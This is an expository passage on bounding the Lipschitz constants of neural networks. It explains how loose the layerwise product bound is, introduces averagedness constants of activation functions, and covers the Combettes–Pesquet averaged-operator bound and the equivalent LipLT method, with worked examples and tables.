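Chaining k copies of network B gives a deeper network that still returns its input unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But each copy doubles the product bound, so the bound overestimates the constant by a factor of 2ᵏ, or 1,024 for ten copies.

A less artificial example comes from Pintore and Després, who examined ReLU networks that approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The construction starts with a hat function g, which rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and falls back with slope −2. Applying g repeatedly, r times in all, gives a sawtooth gᵣ with slopes ±2ʳ, and

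x² = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − g₃(x)/64 − ⋯.

Each hidden layer adds one term, using two neurons to continue the sawtooth and a third to carry the running total. Term r has slopes of ±2ʳ/4ʳ = ±2⁻ʳ, so the true Lipschitz constant stays below 2 at any depth. With one hidden layer, the true constant is 1.5 and the product bound in the ℓ∞ norm is 3. With six hidden layers, the true constant is 1.98 and the product bound is 2,049.

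The product bound almost quadruples with each layer because it combines the steepness of the sawtooth channel with the output weight of the running total. The sawtooth becomes very steep, but it reaches the output with a tiny weight. The running total has an output weight of 1, which keeps the norm of the last matrix above 1.

Random matrices show what happens without any special construction. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2014), in *Bulk and soft-edge universality for singular values*, study products of M independent n × n matrices with complex Gaussian entries. Divide each matrix by √n, so that it preserves the squared length of any fixed vector on average. For large n, the squared singular values of the product then fill the interval from 0 to

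(M + 1)^(M+1) / M^M.

The norm of the matrix product is the square root of the upper end. For M = 1 the upper end is 4, so a single matrix has norm 2, and the product of the M norms is 2ᴹ.

| Number of matrices | Norm of the product | Product of the norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.86 | 32 |
| 10 | 5.34 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The upper end of the interval is close to e(M + 1) for large M, so the true norm grows only like the square root of the depth. Its average growth factor per layer tends to 1, a limit that *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) also derives. These are linear networks without biases or activations, so misalignment explains the whole gap. Each matrix doubles the length of some vectors, but the next matrix hardly stretches the resulting vectors.

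ReLU networks with random weights behave similarly. Dirksen and colleagues consider networks with d inputs, one output and h hidden layers of N neurons each. The weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation √(2/N), or 1 in the last layer. This is a variant of He initialization, a common starting point for training. For sufficiently wide networks without biases, they prove that with high probability the Euclidean Lipschitz constant equals

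√(d ln(eh))

up to a constant factor that does not depend on d, h or N. Going from one hidden layer to 100 increases this expression by a factor of only 2.4. Earlier upper bounds for deep random networks either grew exponentially with depth or, for very wide networks without biases, depended on the logarithm of the width.

The product bound for these networks grows exponentially with depth. A large square matrix with this initialization has a norm of about 2√2, or 2.83. Ten hidden layers have nine such matrices between them, which contribute a factor of about 11,600.

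The theorem requires a width of order d h⁶ ln(eh). For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, this expression is about 2.6 billion, so the result describes an idealized limit and not the networks that people train. If the network has biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, the proven upper bound weakens to order √d (√h + √(ln N)), which is still far from exponential in the depth but no longer matches the lower bound.

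Dirksen and colleagues also cover other norms on the input. For ℓ∞ perturbations, d replaces √d in the formula. For ℓ₁ perturbations, the order is the same as in the Euclidean case, which is surprising because the gradient at a single input suggests a much smaller constant. The ℓ₁ constant is the largest partial derivative at any input. For a network with 784 input coordinates, the largest partial derivative at a fixed input is typically between 3 and 4, but at some other input it is of order √784 = 28.

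The product bound is loose even for small random networks. Pintore and Després generated 1,000 networks with three weight matrices and layers of 8, 10, 6 and 3 units. For each network, they calculated the largest ℓ∞ norm the Jacobian could have if every slope could be chosen freely, which is itself an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This value averaged 14% of the product bound and never exceeded 28%, so the product bound was at least 3.6 times the Lipschitz constant in every network.

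### Gaps in trained networks

The true Lipschitz constant of a trained network is rarely known. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the product bound with the largest Jacobian norm at the training points. That norm cannot exceed the true constant, so the ratio of the product bound to it is an upper limit on the factor by which the product overestimates.

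With two-dimensional inputs, the sampled value can be checked on a dense grid. In one example, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons learned to separate three classes of 15 points each. The product bound was 389, and the largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 136. On a grid of a million points over the whole input square, the largest norm was 144, and it was the same on a square with sides twice as long. The product bound therefore overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 2.7 in this example.

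The gap widens with depth after training too. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. From two hidden layers onward, the product bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3, and the sampled value as depth to the power 2.0. Before training, the sampled value fell as depth increased. Training therefore makes deeper networks more sensitive, but the product bound overstates the effect.

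The product bound also depends on how an analyst divides the network into steps. Pintore and Després trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with two convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and two fully connected layers. Treating each max-pooling operation as a single step gave a product bound of 13,480 in the ℓ₁ norm. Splitting each operation into maxima of two numbers at a time gave 8.6 billion for the same trained network. Every extra step adds a factor to the product, and a factor above 1 raises the bound even when the steps together don't increase any distance.

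Kuang and colleagues put the looseness observed in practice at between 10² and more than 10²⁰. They cite *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) for the lower figure and the 2019 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues for the higher one.

Khromov and Singh found an even larger gap for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and evaluated Jacobians at 200,000 of the training images. The product bound exceeded the largest Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. The bound was already of order 10²⁷ before training, so much of the excess comes from the network's depth and random initial weights. Training increased it further. According to the trends they fitted to the last third of training, the product bound grew about twentyfold between epochs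 60 and 90, while the largest sampled norm grew by about 20%.

Missing a few steep images cannot explain a gap of this size. For the smaller ResNet18, the largest Jacobian norm in a random sample of 200,000 images was about 11% below the largest in the full training set. Khromov and Singh also averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest norms, which gave inputs with higher norms, but by less than a factor of 2. These checks cover only images in or near the training data. The global constant also covers inputs that look nothing like photographs, where the network may be steeper, so the true looseness of the ResNet50 bound could be smaller than the measured gap.

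## Activation functions as averaged operators

The product bound gives every nonexpansive activation a factor of 1, although these functions can behave differently. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, whereas the absolute value can reverse a change without shrinking it. Optimization theory measures this difference with a number α between 0 and 1, the averagedness constant. In *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, Combettes and Pesquet (2019) showed that the most common activations have such a constant and used it to derive a tighter bound for whole networks.

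### Nonexpansive, averaged and firmly nonexpansive

Let R be an operator, meaning a map from a vector space to itself. R is α-averaged if there is a nonexpansive operator Q, one that never increases distances, with

R = (1 − α) Id + α Q,

where Id is the identity. R therefore moves each point x a fraction α of the way from x to Q(x). With α = 1, the definition only requires R to be nonexpansive. With α = 0, it leaves only the identity. An operator is firmly nonexpansive if it satisfies the definition with α = ½.

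Optimization researchers use these operators because repeatedly applying one with α < 1 converges to a fixed point, if it has any. A rotation of the plane by 90° is nonexpansive, but repeating it moves a point around the origin forever. The average of this rotation and the identity is firmly nonexpansive, and repeating it makes every point spiral toward the origin.

An α-averaged operator is also averaged with every larger constant, so the smallest α is the informative one. *How averaged is the composition of two linear projections?* (2023) introduced this value as the "modulus of averagedness". Below, the α of an activation means this smallest value.

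Huang, Ryu and Yin (2019), in *Tight Coefficients of Averaged Operators via Scaled Relative Graph*, use a helpful picture. For each pair of inputs, let Δ be the difference between the inputs and ΔR the difference between the outputs. Plot a point in the plane at distance ‖ΔR‖ / ‖Δ‖ from the origin, in the direction given by the angle between ΔR and Δ. For a nonexpansive operator, all the points lie in the unit disc. For an α-averaged operator, the definition gives

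‖ΔR − (1 − α)Δ‖ ≤ α‖Δ‖,

so they lie in a smaller disc with centre 1 − α and radius α. The 90° rotation produces only the point at the top of the unit circle, which lies outside every disc with α < 1, so its α is 1. Song and Wang (2025), in *On Bauschke-Bendit-Moursi modulus of averagedness and classifications of averaged nonexpansive operators*, prove that every orthogonal matrix except the identity has α = 1.

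If α is below ½, the disc does not contain the origin, and output distances are at least 1 − 2α times the input distances. Song and Wang show that such an operator has a Lipschitz inverse. An activation that maps different inputs to the same output, as ReLU does, therefore cannot have α below ½.

### Slopes determine α

For a function of one variable, Δ and ΔR are numbers, so only the part of the disc on the real line matters, which is the interval [1 − 2α, 1]. The function is therefore α-averaged exactly when the slopes of all its chords lie in this interval.

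To prove this algebraically for α > 0, solve the definition for Q:

Q = (R − (1 − α) Id) / α.

If a chord of R has slope s, the corresponding chord of Q has slope (s − 1 + α)/α. Q is nonexpansive exactly when this value always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying by α and adding 1 − α turns this condition into 1 − 2α ≤ s ≤ 1. For a nonexpansive function whose lowest slope is s_min, the smallest constant is therefore

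α = (1 − s_min)/2.

If the slopes approach a lower limit without reaching it, s_min is that limit. Song and Wang also give a version with generalized derivatives, which covers functions with kinks.

ReLU has slopes 0 and 1, so α = ½. Its decomposition is

ReLU(t) = ½ t + ½ |t|,

with the absolute value as Q. Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope a for negative inputs, which gives α = (1 − a)/2. The slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1 and approach 0 for large inputs, so α = ½. The sigmoid is never steeper than ¼, but it also has α = ½ because only the lowest slope matters.

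Swish, t/(1 + e^(−t)), has slopes from about −0.0998 to 1.0998. Because its slope can exceed 1, it is not averaged for any α. Combettes and Pesquet multiply it by 10/11, which brings the highest slope just below 1 and the lowest to −0.091. The resulting α is about 0.545, which they give as 0.546. Keeping the network unchanged requires multiplying the next weight matrix by 11/10, so a Lipschitz bound for the network still includes the extra steepness.

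| Activation | Slopes | α |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU with a = 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.45 |
| ReLU, tanh | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Swish × 10/11 | −0.091 to 1 | 0.545 |
| GELU ÷ 1.13 | −0.114 to 1 | 0.557 |
| Gaussian, e^(−t²) | −0.858 to 0.858 | 0.929 |
| Absolute value, sine | −1 to 1 | 1 |

In a layer that applies a scalar activation to each neuron, the largest α among the neurons is a valid constant for the whole layer. Biases do not affect it, since they only shift the graphs. The constant must hold for all real inputs to the activation, so a negative slope counts even if no input to the network ever reaches it. For example, the sine has α = 1 globally, but its slopes between −π/2 and π/2 range from 0 to 1, so α = ½ would suffice for a sine neuron whose inputs provably stay in that interval.

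### Proximity operators

ReLU(t) is the non-negative number closest to t, which makes it a simple example of a proximity operator. Let φ be a convex function that may take the value +∞ and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Its proximity operator maps t to the number u that minimizes

φ(u) + ½(u − t)².

For ReLU, φ is 0 for u ≥ 0 and +∞ for u < 0.

Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, build on the fact that the scalar proximity operators are exactly the increasing nonexpansive functions, where "increasing" allows flat stretches. The reason is easiest to see when φ is smooth. At the minimum, the derivative vanishes, so

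t = u + φ′(u).

The proximity operator of φ is the inverse of the function u + φ′(u). Since φ is convex, φ′ never decreases, so this function has slopes of at least 1 and its inverse has slopes between 0 and 1. Conversely, if R is increasing and nonexpansive, its inverse has slopes of at least 1, so R⁻¹(u) − u never decreases and is the derivative of a convex function φ. Flat stretches of R become jumps in the inverse and need slightly more care.

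For tanh, this recipe gives φ′(u) = artanh(u) − u for |u| < 1. Integrating yields

φ(u) = ½[(1 + u) ln(1 + u) + (1 − u) ln(1 − u) − u²],

with φ = +∞ outside [−1, 1] because tanh never produces such values. The 2018 paper lists the corresponding functions for more than ten activations. By the slope rule, they all have α ≤ ½.

Activations that sometimes decrease are also related to proximity operators. In their 2019 paper, Combettes and Pesquet write every α-averaged scalar function as

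R(t) = t + 2α (P(t) − t),

where P is a proximity operator. If P is ReLU, values of 2α between 0 and 1 give leaky ReLU, 2α = 1 gives ReLU, and 2α = 2 gives the absolute value. In the last case, a negative t moves past 0 to its mirror image.

Proximity operators remain firmly nonexpansive in any number of variables. Softmax is a proximity operator once 1/N is subtracted from each of its N outputs, so it is not the reason self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. In two or more dimensions, some firmly nonexpansive operators are not proximity operators. For example, the midpoint between the identity and the 90° rotation is firmly nonexpansive, but its matrix is not symmetric, and the matrix of a linear proximity operator must be.

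### Activations that act on several neurons at once

Max-pooling returns one number for a block of N inputs, so it does not map a space to itself and has no α of its own. Combettes and Pesquet split it into an operator S that sorts the block in ascending order and a matrix that picks the last entry. Sorting does not change the length of a vector, and by the rearrangement inequality ⟨S(x), S(y)⟩ ≥ ⟨x, y⟩. Hence

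‖S(x) − S(y)‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨S(x), S(y)⟩ ≤ ‖x − y‖²,

and sorting is nonexpansive. However, its α is 1. It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (2, −1) to (−1, 2), so it turns the difference (1, −1) into (−1, 1), a complete reversal with no loss of length.

Some networks mix max-pooling and average pooling. If the maximum has weight ω and the average has weight 1 − ω, the operator is α-averaged with α = (1 + ω)/2, so α falls from 1 for pure max-pooling to ½ for pure averaging.

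*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) introduced GroupSort, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it maps (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). This leaves a + b unchanged and replaces a − b with |a − b|, so α = 1, as for the absolute value. Larger groups also have α = 1, but they do not fit the formula with a proximity operator. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that sorting three entries can permute them in a cycle, which gives a non-symmetric Jacobian.

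GroupSort's high α follows from its design. Luo and colleagues explain that a network with constrained layer norms must preserve gradient norms at each layer to remain expressive. GroupSort preserves them because its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, while ReLU does not because it sets some slopes to zero. But an activation that preserves the length of the difference between two inputs while changing its direction must have α = 1.

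Capsule networks, as in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), group neurons into vectors and apply a squashing function to each vector s:

squash(s) = ‖s‖ s / (1 + ‖s‖²).

The squashing function in capsule networks keeps the direction of its input vector s and reduces its length to less than 1. The output length, as a function of the input length, has a maximum slope of 3√3/8, or about 0.6495. *CapsAcc* (2018), a paper on capsule network hardware, reports the same value. Combettes and Pesquet multiply the function by 8/(3√3), which raises the maximum slope to 1, and prove that the scaled function is a proximity operator. Its averagedness constant α is ½, because its slope at the origin is 0. This proof covers only the squashing function. Capsule networks also recompute the weights between capsules for each input, whereas Combettes and Pesquet's model assumes fixed weight matrices.

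This theory gives no improvement for the absolute value, the sine, sorting and GroupSort, which all have α = 1. If all of a network's hidden activations have α = 1, Combettes and Pesquet's network bound equals the product bound. No improvement is possible when the product bound is already exact, as it is for a single absolute value with weight 1.

### Composing averaged operators

Applying one averaged operator after another on the same space gives an averaged operator. If the two constants are α₁ and α₂, both below 1, the composition is averaged with

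α = (α₁ + α₂ − 2α₁α₂) / (1 − α₁α₂).

Ogura and Yamada found this rule in 2002. Combettes and Yamada (2014), in *Compositions and Convex Combinations of Averaged Nonexpansive Operators*, give a different proof, based on an equivalent quadratic inequality, and extend the rule to m operators:

α/(1 − α) = α₁/(1 − α₁) + ⋯ + α_m/(1 − α_m).

Each firmly nonexpansive operator adds 1 to the right-hand side, so m of them give α = m/(m + 1). For example, α is 2/3 for two operators and 10/11 for ten.

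One example is projecting a point in the plane onto the horizontal axis and then onto the diagonal line through the origin and (1, 1). Each projection has α = ½, so the rule gives α = ⅔ for the composition. The first projection maps (1, −2) to (1, 0), and the second maps (1, 0) to (½, ½). Both leave the origin fixed, so the composition turns the difference between (1, −2) and the origin by about 108°. Firmly nonexpansive operators never turn the difference between two points by more than 90°, so the composition is not firmly nonexpansive, and its α must be greater than ½.

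The exact value for two different lines through the origin is (1 + c)/(2 + c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. This expression is a special case of the formula in *How averaged is the composition of two linear projections?* At 45°, it gives 0.631, slightly below the rule's 0.667. As the angle shrinks toward zero, c approaches 1 and the exact value approaches ⅔, so the rule cannot be improved for α₁ = α₂ = ½. Huang and colleagues proved that the rule is the best possible for every pair of constants when nothing else is known about the operators.

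The composition rule can overestimate α when more is known about the operators. If tanh is applied twice to the same neuron, the slope of the composition is the product of two slopes between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The composition therefore still has α = ½, while the rule gives ⅔.

### A weight matrix between two activations

A network applies a weight matrix W between consecutive activations, so the composition rule covers the whole network only if W can be treated as another operator in the composition. This requires W to be square and have norm at most 1. Most weight matrices fail at least one of these conditions.

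Even when a matrix meets both conditions, the rule may guarantee only that the composition is nonexpansive. Suppose W rotates the plane by 90° between two ReLU activations, each with α = ½. Since W has α = 1, the rule gives α = 1 for the composition, and no smaller value is possible. The composition maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, ReLU(x₁)), so it sends (0, 0) to itself and (1, 0) to (0, 1). The difference between these two inputs keeps its length and turns by 90°, which is impossible for α < 1.

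In their 2018 paper, which studies what happens when a block of layers repeats indefinitely, Combettes and Pesquet derive conditions that take the matrices into account. For two firmly nonexpansive activations R₁ and R₂, and matrices for which the output has the same dimension as the input, the map R₂W₂R₁W₁ is α-averaged if

‖W₂W₁ − 4(1 − α)I‖ + ‖W₂W₁‖ + 2‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ≤ 4α.

At α = 1, the condition requires the average of ‖W₂W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ to be at most 1. Diagonal matrices with entries (1.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.2) satisfy it, since the average of 0.48 and 1.44 is 0.96. The two-layer map is then nonexpansive, although both matrices have norms above 1 and the product bound is 1.44. The condition is sufficient but not always sharp. When both matrices are the identity, it gives α = ¾, while the composition rule gives ⅔.

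Only nonexpansive maps can be averaged, and an ordinarily trained network may have a Lipschitz constant far above 1. The theory is still useful for such a network because each activation can be written as (1 − α) Id + α Q. Combettes and Pesquet's network bound applies this decomposition layer by layer. In the identity part, neighbouring weight matrices multiply directly, so the bound can use the norm of their product instead of the product of their norms.

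## The averaged-operator bound

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show how the bound of Combettes and Pesquet, written θ, follows from the decomposition (1 − α) Id + α Q. With the bias absorbed into Q, the outputs for inputs x and y differ by

(1 − α) W₂W₁(x − y) + α W₂(Q(W₁x) − Q(W₁y)).

In the identity part, nothing separates the two matrices, so the length of W₂W₁(x − y) is at most ‖W₂W₁‖ ‖x − y‖. In the other part, Q stands between them. All we know about Q is that it does not increase distances, which gives ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖x − y‖. By the triangle inequality, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most

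θ = (1 − α) ‖W₂W₁‖ + α ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

For ReLU, with α = ½, this is the midpoint between the norm of the product and the product of the norms.

In network A, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0 and the product bound is 2, so θ = 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. In network B, W₂W₁ = 1 + 1 = 2, so θ = 2, the same as the product bound. No bound based on the weights alone can be lower for network B, because setting its biases to 1 raises its true constant to 2.

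### Cutting the network into blocks

A three-layer network has two activations between its weight matrices. Each of them contributes either its identity part, which lets the neighbouring matrices multiply, or its nonexpansive part, which cuts the product at that point. With ReLU, the four combinations have equal weight:

θ = ¼ ( ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ).

Because Q is nonlinear, Q(u + v) is generally not Q(u) + Q(v), so we cannot multiply everything out at once. Combettes and Pesquet start at the output and split only the last activation. Its identity part leaves a two-layer network with matrices W₃W₂ and W₁. Its nonexpansive part leaves a two-layer network with matrices W₂ and W₁, whose bound is multiplied by ‖W₃‖. Applying the two-layer bound to each part and averaging the results gives the four terms. Repeating this step proves the bound for any number of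 layers.

Pintore and Després found a shorter proof for activations that act on each neuron separately. They start from the Jacobian, in which each activation appears as a diagonal matrix D of slopes between 0 and 1. Any such matrix equals ½(I + Z), where Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. Because every factor in the Jacobian is linear, the whole product can be expanded in one step. Z also has norm at most 1 in the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, so θ is valid in those norms too. The original proof is limited to the Euclidean norm but also covers activations that mix several neurons.

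For m layers, let J be the set of activations at which a cut is made, and let σ_J be the product of the norms of the resulting blocks. With five layers and cuts after layers 2 and 3, for example, σ_J = ‖W₅W₄‖ ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂W₁‖. The general bound is

θ = Σ β_J σ_J, summed over all subsets J of {1, …, m − 1},

where β_J is the product of αⱼ over the cuts j in J and of 1 − αⱼ over the remaining activations.

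Suppose we cut at each activation j independently with probability αⱼ. Then the weight β_J is the probability of getting exactly the cuts in J, and θ is the expected product of the block norms.

### What lies below and above θ

The coin flips make two properties of θ easy to prove. Since ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ for any two matrices, an extra cut can only raise σ_J or leave it the same. Every σ_J therefore lies between ‖W_m ⋯ W₁‖, which has no cuts, and the product bound, which has all of them. An average of such values lies in the same range:

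‖W_m ⋯ W₁‖ ≤ θ ≤ ‖W_m‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

θ reaches its lower end when every α is 0, which makes the network linear, and its upper end when every α is 1. Increasing any αⱼ never decreases θ, because it makes the cut at activation j more likely. Combettes and Pesquet take this as a reason to prefer activations with α ≤ ½. The argument applies to the bound and not to the true constant, which may behave differently.

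The left-hand side is a lower bound on θ, but not on the true Lipschitz constant. In network B, ‖W₂W₁‖ is 2 and the true constant is 1. In network A, ‖W₂W₁‖ is 0 and the true constant is again 1. The norm of a network with its activations removed is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the network's true Lipschitz constant.

A two-layer example in the same paper shows that this can happen even when all the weights are positive. Its activation reflects the hidden vector, applies tanh to each coordinate and reflects the result back. Here ‖W₂W₁‖ is 54.72, but a small perturbation of one input moved the output by 58.18 times the perturbation's length. The product bound is 66.29 and θ is 60.50. The true Lipschitz constant lies between 58.18 and 60.50, so θ is at most 4% too high.

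### The recursion

The sum has 2^(m−1) terms, which is 512 for ten layers and about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for fifty. Fortunately, many terms share factors. Let θₖ be the bound for the first k layers, and group the terms of θ_m by the position i of the last cut. The layers after i form a single block, and the cuts before i add up to θᵢ. With α₀ = θ₀ = 1 to cover the case of no cuts, this gives

θ_m = Σ αᵢ θᵢ (1 − α_{i+1}) ⋯ (1 − α_{m−1}) ‖W_m ⋯ W_{i+1}‖, summed over i = 0, …, m − 1.

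For a ReLU network, the first three steps are

θ₁ = ‖W₁‖,
θ₂ = ½ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ ‖W₂‖ θ₁,
θ₃ = ¼ ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ¼ ‖W₃W₂‖ θ₁ + ½ ‖W₃‖ θ₂.

Substituting θ₁ and θ₂ into the last line recovers the four-term formula. The recursion needs one norm for every block of consecutive layers, or m(m + 1)/2 in total. That is 55 norms for ten layers and 1,275 for fifty.

### How much θ can gain

One of the terms in θ is the product bound. In a ReLU network, this term has weight 1/2^(m−1) and the other terms are nonnegative, so θ is at least 1/2^(m−1) times the product bound.

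Chains of the two running networks show that θ can be exact or no better than the product bound. After adjacent linear maps are merged, a chain of ten copies of either network has eleven weight matrices and a product bound of 1,024. For network A, the product of any two neighbouring matrices is zero, so only the term with all ten cuts is nonzero, and θ = 1,024/2¹⁰ = 1, which is exact. For network B, neighbouring matrices are perfectly aligned, so every term equals 1,024. θ is therefore also 1,024, although the true constant is 1.

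Even where θ improves on the product bound, it can keep much of that bound's looseness. Rescaling one neuron of network A by a factor of 100 raised the product bound from 2 to 100 without changing the function. The product W₂W₁ stays at zero, so θ rises from 1 to 50. θ can also be loose without any rescaling. For diagonal weight matrices with entries (3, ½) and (½, 3), the true constant is 1.5, the product bound is 9, and θ is 5.25, halfway between them.

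For a more typical case, Combettes and Pesquet generated 1,000 small three-layer networks with normally distributed weights. On average, θ was 0.67 times the product bound, which makes certified radii about 1.5 times as large. The lowest ratio was 0.51, still far above the minimum of 0.25 for three layers. The norm of the full weight product averaged 0.37 times the product bound, so the four-term formula implies that the terms with one cut averaged about 0.65 times the bound.

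In the ℓ∞ version of this experiment by Pintore and Després, the largest Jacobian norm over all choices of slopes averaged 14% of the product bound, while θ averaged 45% and never fell below 37%. So θ was typically about three times as large as a bound that ignores the biases needs to be.

The effect of depth can be calculated for wide random networks. Liu, Wang and Zhang's formula gives the limiting norm of a product of any number of square Gaussian matrices, scaled so that each has norm 2. Inserting these values into the recursion for ReLU networks gives:

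| Layers | θ | Product bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.30 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 32 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000037 |

Each additional layer eventually multiplies θ by about 1.62, compared with 2 for the product bound. He initialization makes every matrix larger by a factor of √2, which raises these rates to 2.30 and 2.83. Under that initialization, the theorem of Dirksen and colleagues shows that the true Lipschitz constant of a very wide network hardly grows with depth. So θ is smaller than the product bound by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, but it still overestimates the true constant by an exponentially growing factor.

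The ReLU networks that approximate x² lead to the same conclusion, and their true constant is known. With six hidden layers, θ is 66 in the ℓ∞ norm, while the true constant is 1.98 and the product bound is 2,049. Each added layer nearly quadruples the product bound but halves its weight in θ, so this term makes θ roughly double. At six layers it contributes 2,049/64, or about 32, almost half of θ.

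### A sharper version for two norms

Pintore and Després improve θ in the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms. They multiply the matrices within each block, as before, but then take the absolute value of each entry, multiply the blocks together, and take the norm of the result. With five layers and cuts after layers 2 and 3, the term ‖W₅W₄‖ ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂W₁‖ becomes ‖ |W₅W₄| |W₃| |W₂W₁| ‖. The new term is never larger, and the bound remains valid because the diagonal matrices Z at the cuts cannot increase the absolute value of any entry.

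For the x² networks above, this sharper bound equals the true constant at all six depths compared. This result depends on how the network represents the function. If the same hat function is instead built as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), the bound grows linearly with depth. On the random networks, the sharper bound averaged 29% of the product bound, compared with 45% for θ.

The authors also tested trained convolutional networks. To include max-pooling, they write the largest of several numbers as half the sum of all the numbers plus half the difference between the largest and the sum of the others. For the MNIST network with a product bound of 13,480 in the ℓ₁ norm, θ was 2,488 and the sharper bound was 1,216.

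The drawback of the sharper bound is that calculating it still involves all 2^(m−1) terms, because each is the norm of one long matrix product. The recursion for θ works because each of its terms is a product of separate norms, which other terms can reuse.

### LipLT

In control theory, *loop transformation* means moving a linear part of a nonlinear component into the linear system around it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses it to make a semidefinite certificate easier to optimize during training. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* uses it to derive LipLT, a bound based on matrix norms alone.

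Suppose the slopes of an activation φ lie between a and b. LipLT subtracts a line with the middle slope:

ψ(t) = φ(t) − ½(a + b) t.

The slopes of ψ lie between −½(b − a) and ½(b − a). For ReLU, ψ(t) is ½|t|, which is only half as steep as ReLU itself. Replacing φ by the line plus ψ in a network with one hidden layer gives the bound

½(a + b) ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½(b − a) ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

This is the averaged-operator decomposition in different notation. The slopes of an α-averaged scalar activation lie in the interval [1 − 2α, 1]. The interval's midpoint, 1 − α, and half-width, α, are the two weights in θ. The paper proves by induction that LipLT and θ are equal for networks without skip connections whose activations have slopes in [0, 1], so the two methods return the same number for plain ReLU networks. It presents the recursive form as an advantage over the earlier work, but Combettes and Pesquet's paper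 already contains an equivalent recursion.

Subtracting the middle slope is the best choice for such a network. If we subtract ct from ReLU instead, with c ≥ 0, the bound becomes

c ‖W₂W₁‖ + max(c, 1 − c) ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

Between 0 and ½, raising c reduces the second term at least as fast as it increases the first. Beyond ½, both terms grow. Setting c = 0 gives the product bound.

LipLT treats steepness more generally than θ does. The sigmoid has slopes between 0 and ¼, so LipLT's two weights are both ⅛, whereas θ with α = ½ uses ½ for each and is four times as large. Rescaling the sigmoid before computing θ would remove this difference. LipLT gives Swish weights of 0.5 and 0.5998 without the rescaling that an averaged operator requires.

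LipLT also covers residual networks, which Combettes and Pesquet's model does not. For a block x + Gφ(Wx) with ReLU, it gives

‖I + ½GW‖ + ½ ‖G‖ ‖W‖.

For x − ReLU(x), the bound is ½ + ½ = 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant, while the sum rule gives 2. For x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|, the bound is again exact at 1, while the sum rule gives 3. The bound is tighter because it combines the skip connection with the linear part of the activation before taking a norm, so the two can cancel.

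### Speed and tightness in practice

Power iteration can compute the norm of a long matrix product without forming the product, by passing a vector forward through the layers of the block and then back again. But the blocks overlap, and for m layers they contain m(m + 1)(m + 2)/6 matrices in total. With ten layers, one forward pass through every block takes 220 matrix–vector multiplications, compared with 10 for the product bound.

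A graphics processor can do most of this work in parallel. At each layer, LipLT collects the vectors from all the blocks that include that layer and passes them through it as one batch. With ten layers, a batch contains at most 30 vectors. If the processor handles a batch about as quickly as a single vector, the running time grows in proportion to the depth, as it does for the product bound. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* reports this linear growth in timings of networks with up to 15 layers.

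Classification requires a bound on f_i − f_j for every pair of classes. These functions differ only in the last layer, so LipLT can reuse the recursion up to that point. The remaining matrix products are single rows, and one backward pass gives their norms. For Tiny-ImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes and nearly 20,000 pairs, even this was too slow for training, so the researchers used the product rule for the last layer.

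The other norms still come from power iteration. During training, the researchers used 5 or 10 steps per norm, starting from the vectors saved at the previous update. These estimates are good enough to guide training, but a certificate needs an upper bound on every norm, as it does with the product bound.

On an MNIST network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained to have large certified radii, the product bound for f_i − f_j averaged 266 over all pairs of classes. LipLT reduced this average to 64, a factor of 4.2. The bound for the whole score vector, multiplied by √2 as in the certified-radius formula, fell from 2,760 to 420, a factor of 6.6. The largest possible reduction for the whole seven-layer network was a factor of 2⁶ = 64.

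The gain depends on how the network was trained. Training on CIFAR-10 with the product bound in the loss made that bound almost equal to LipLT's. LipSDP gives tighter bounds than LipLT, but its semidefinite program limits it to much smaller networks.

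## The worst activation pattern and how hard it is to find

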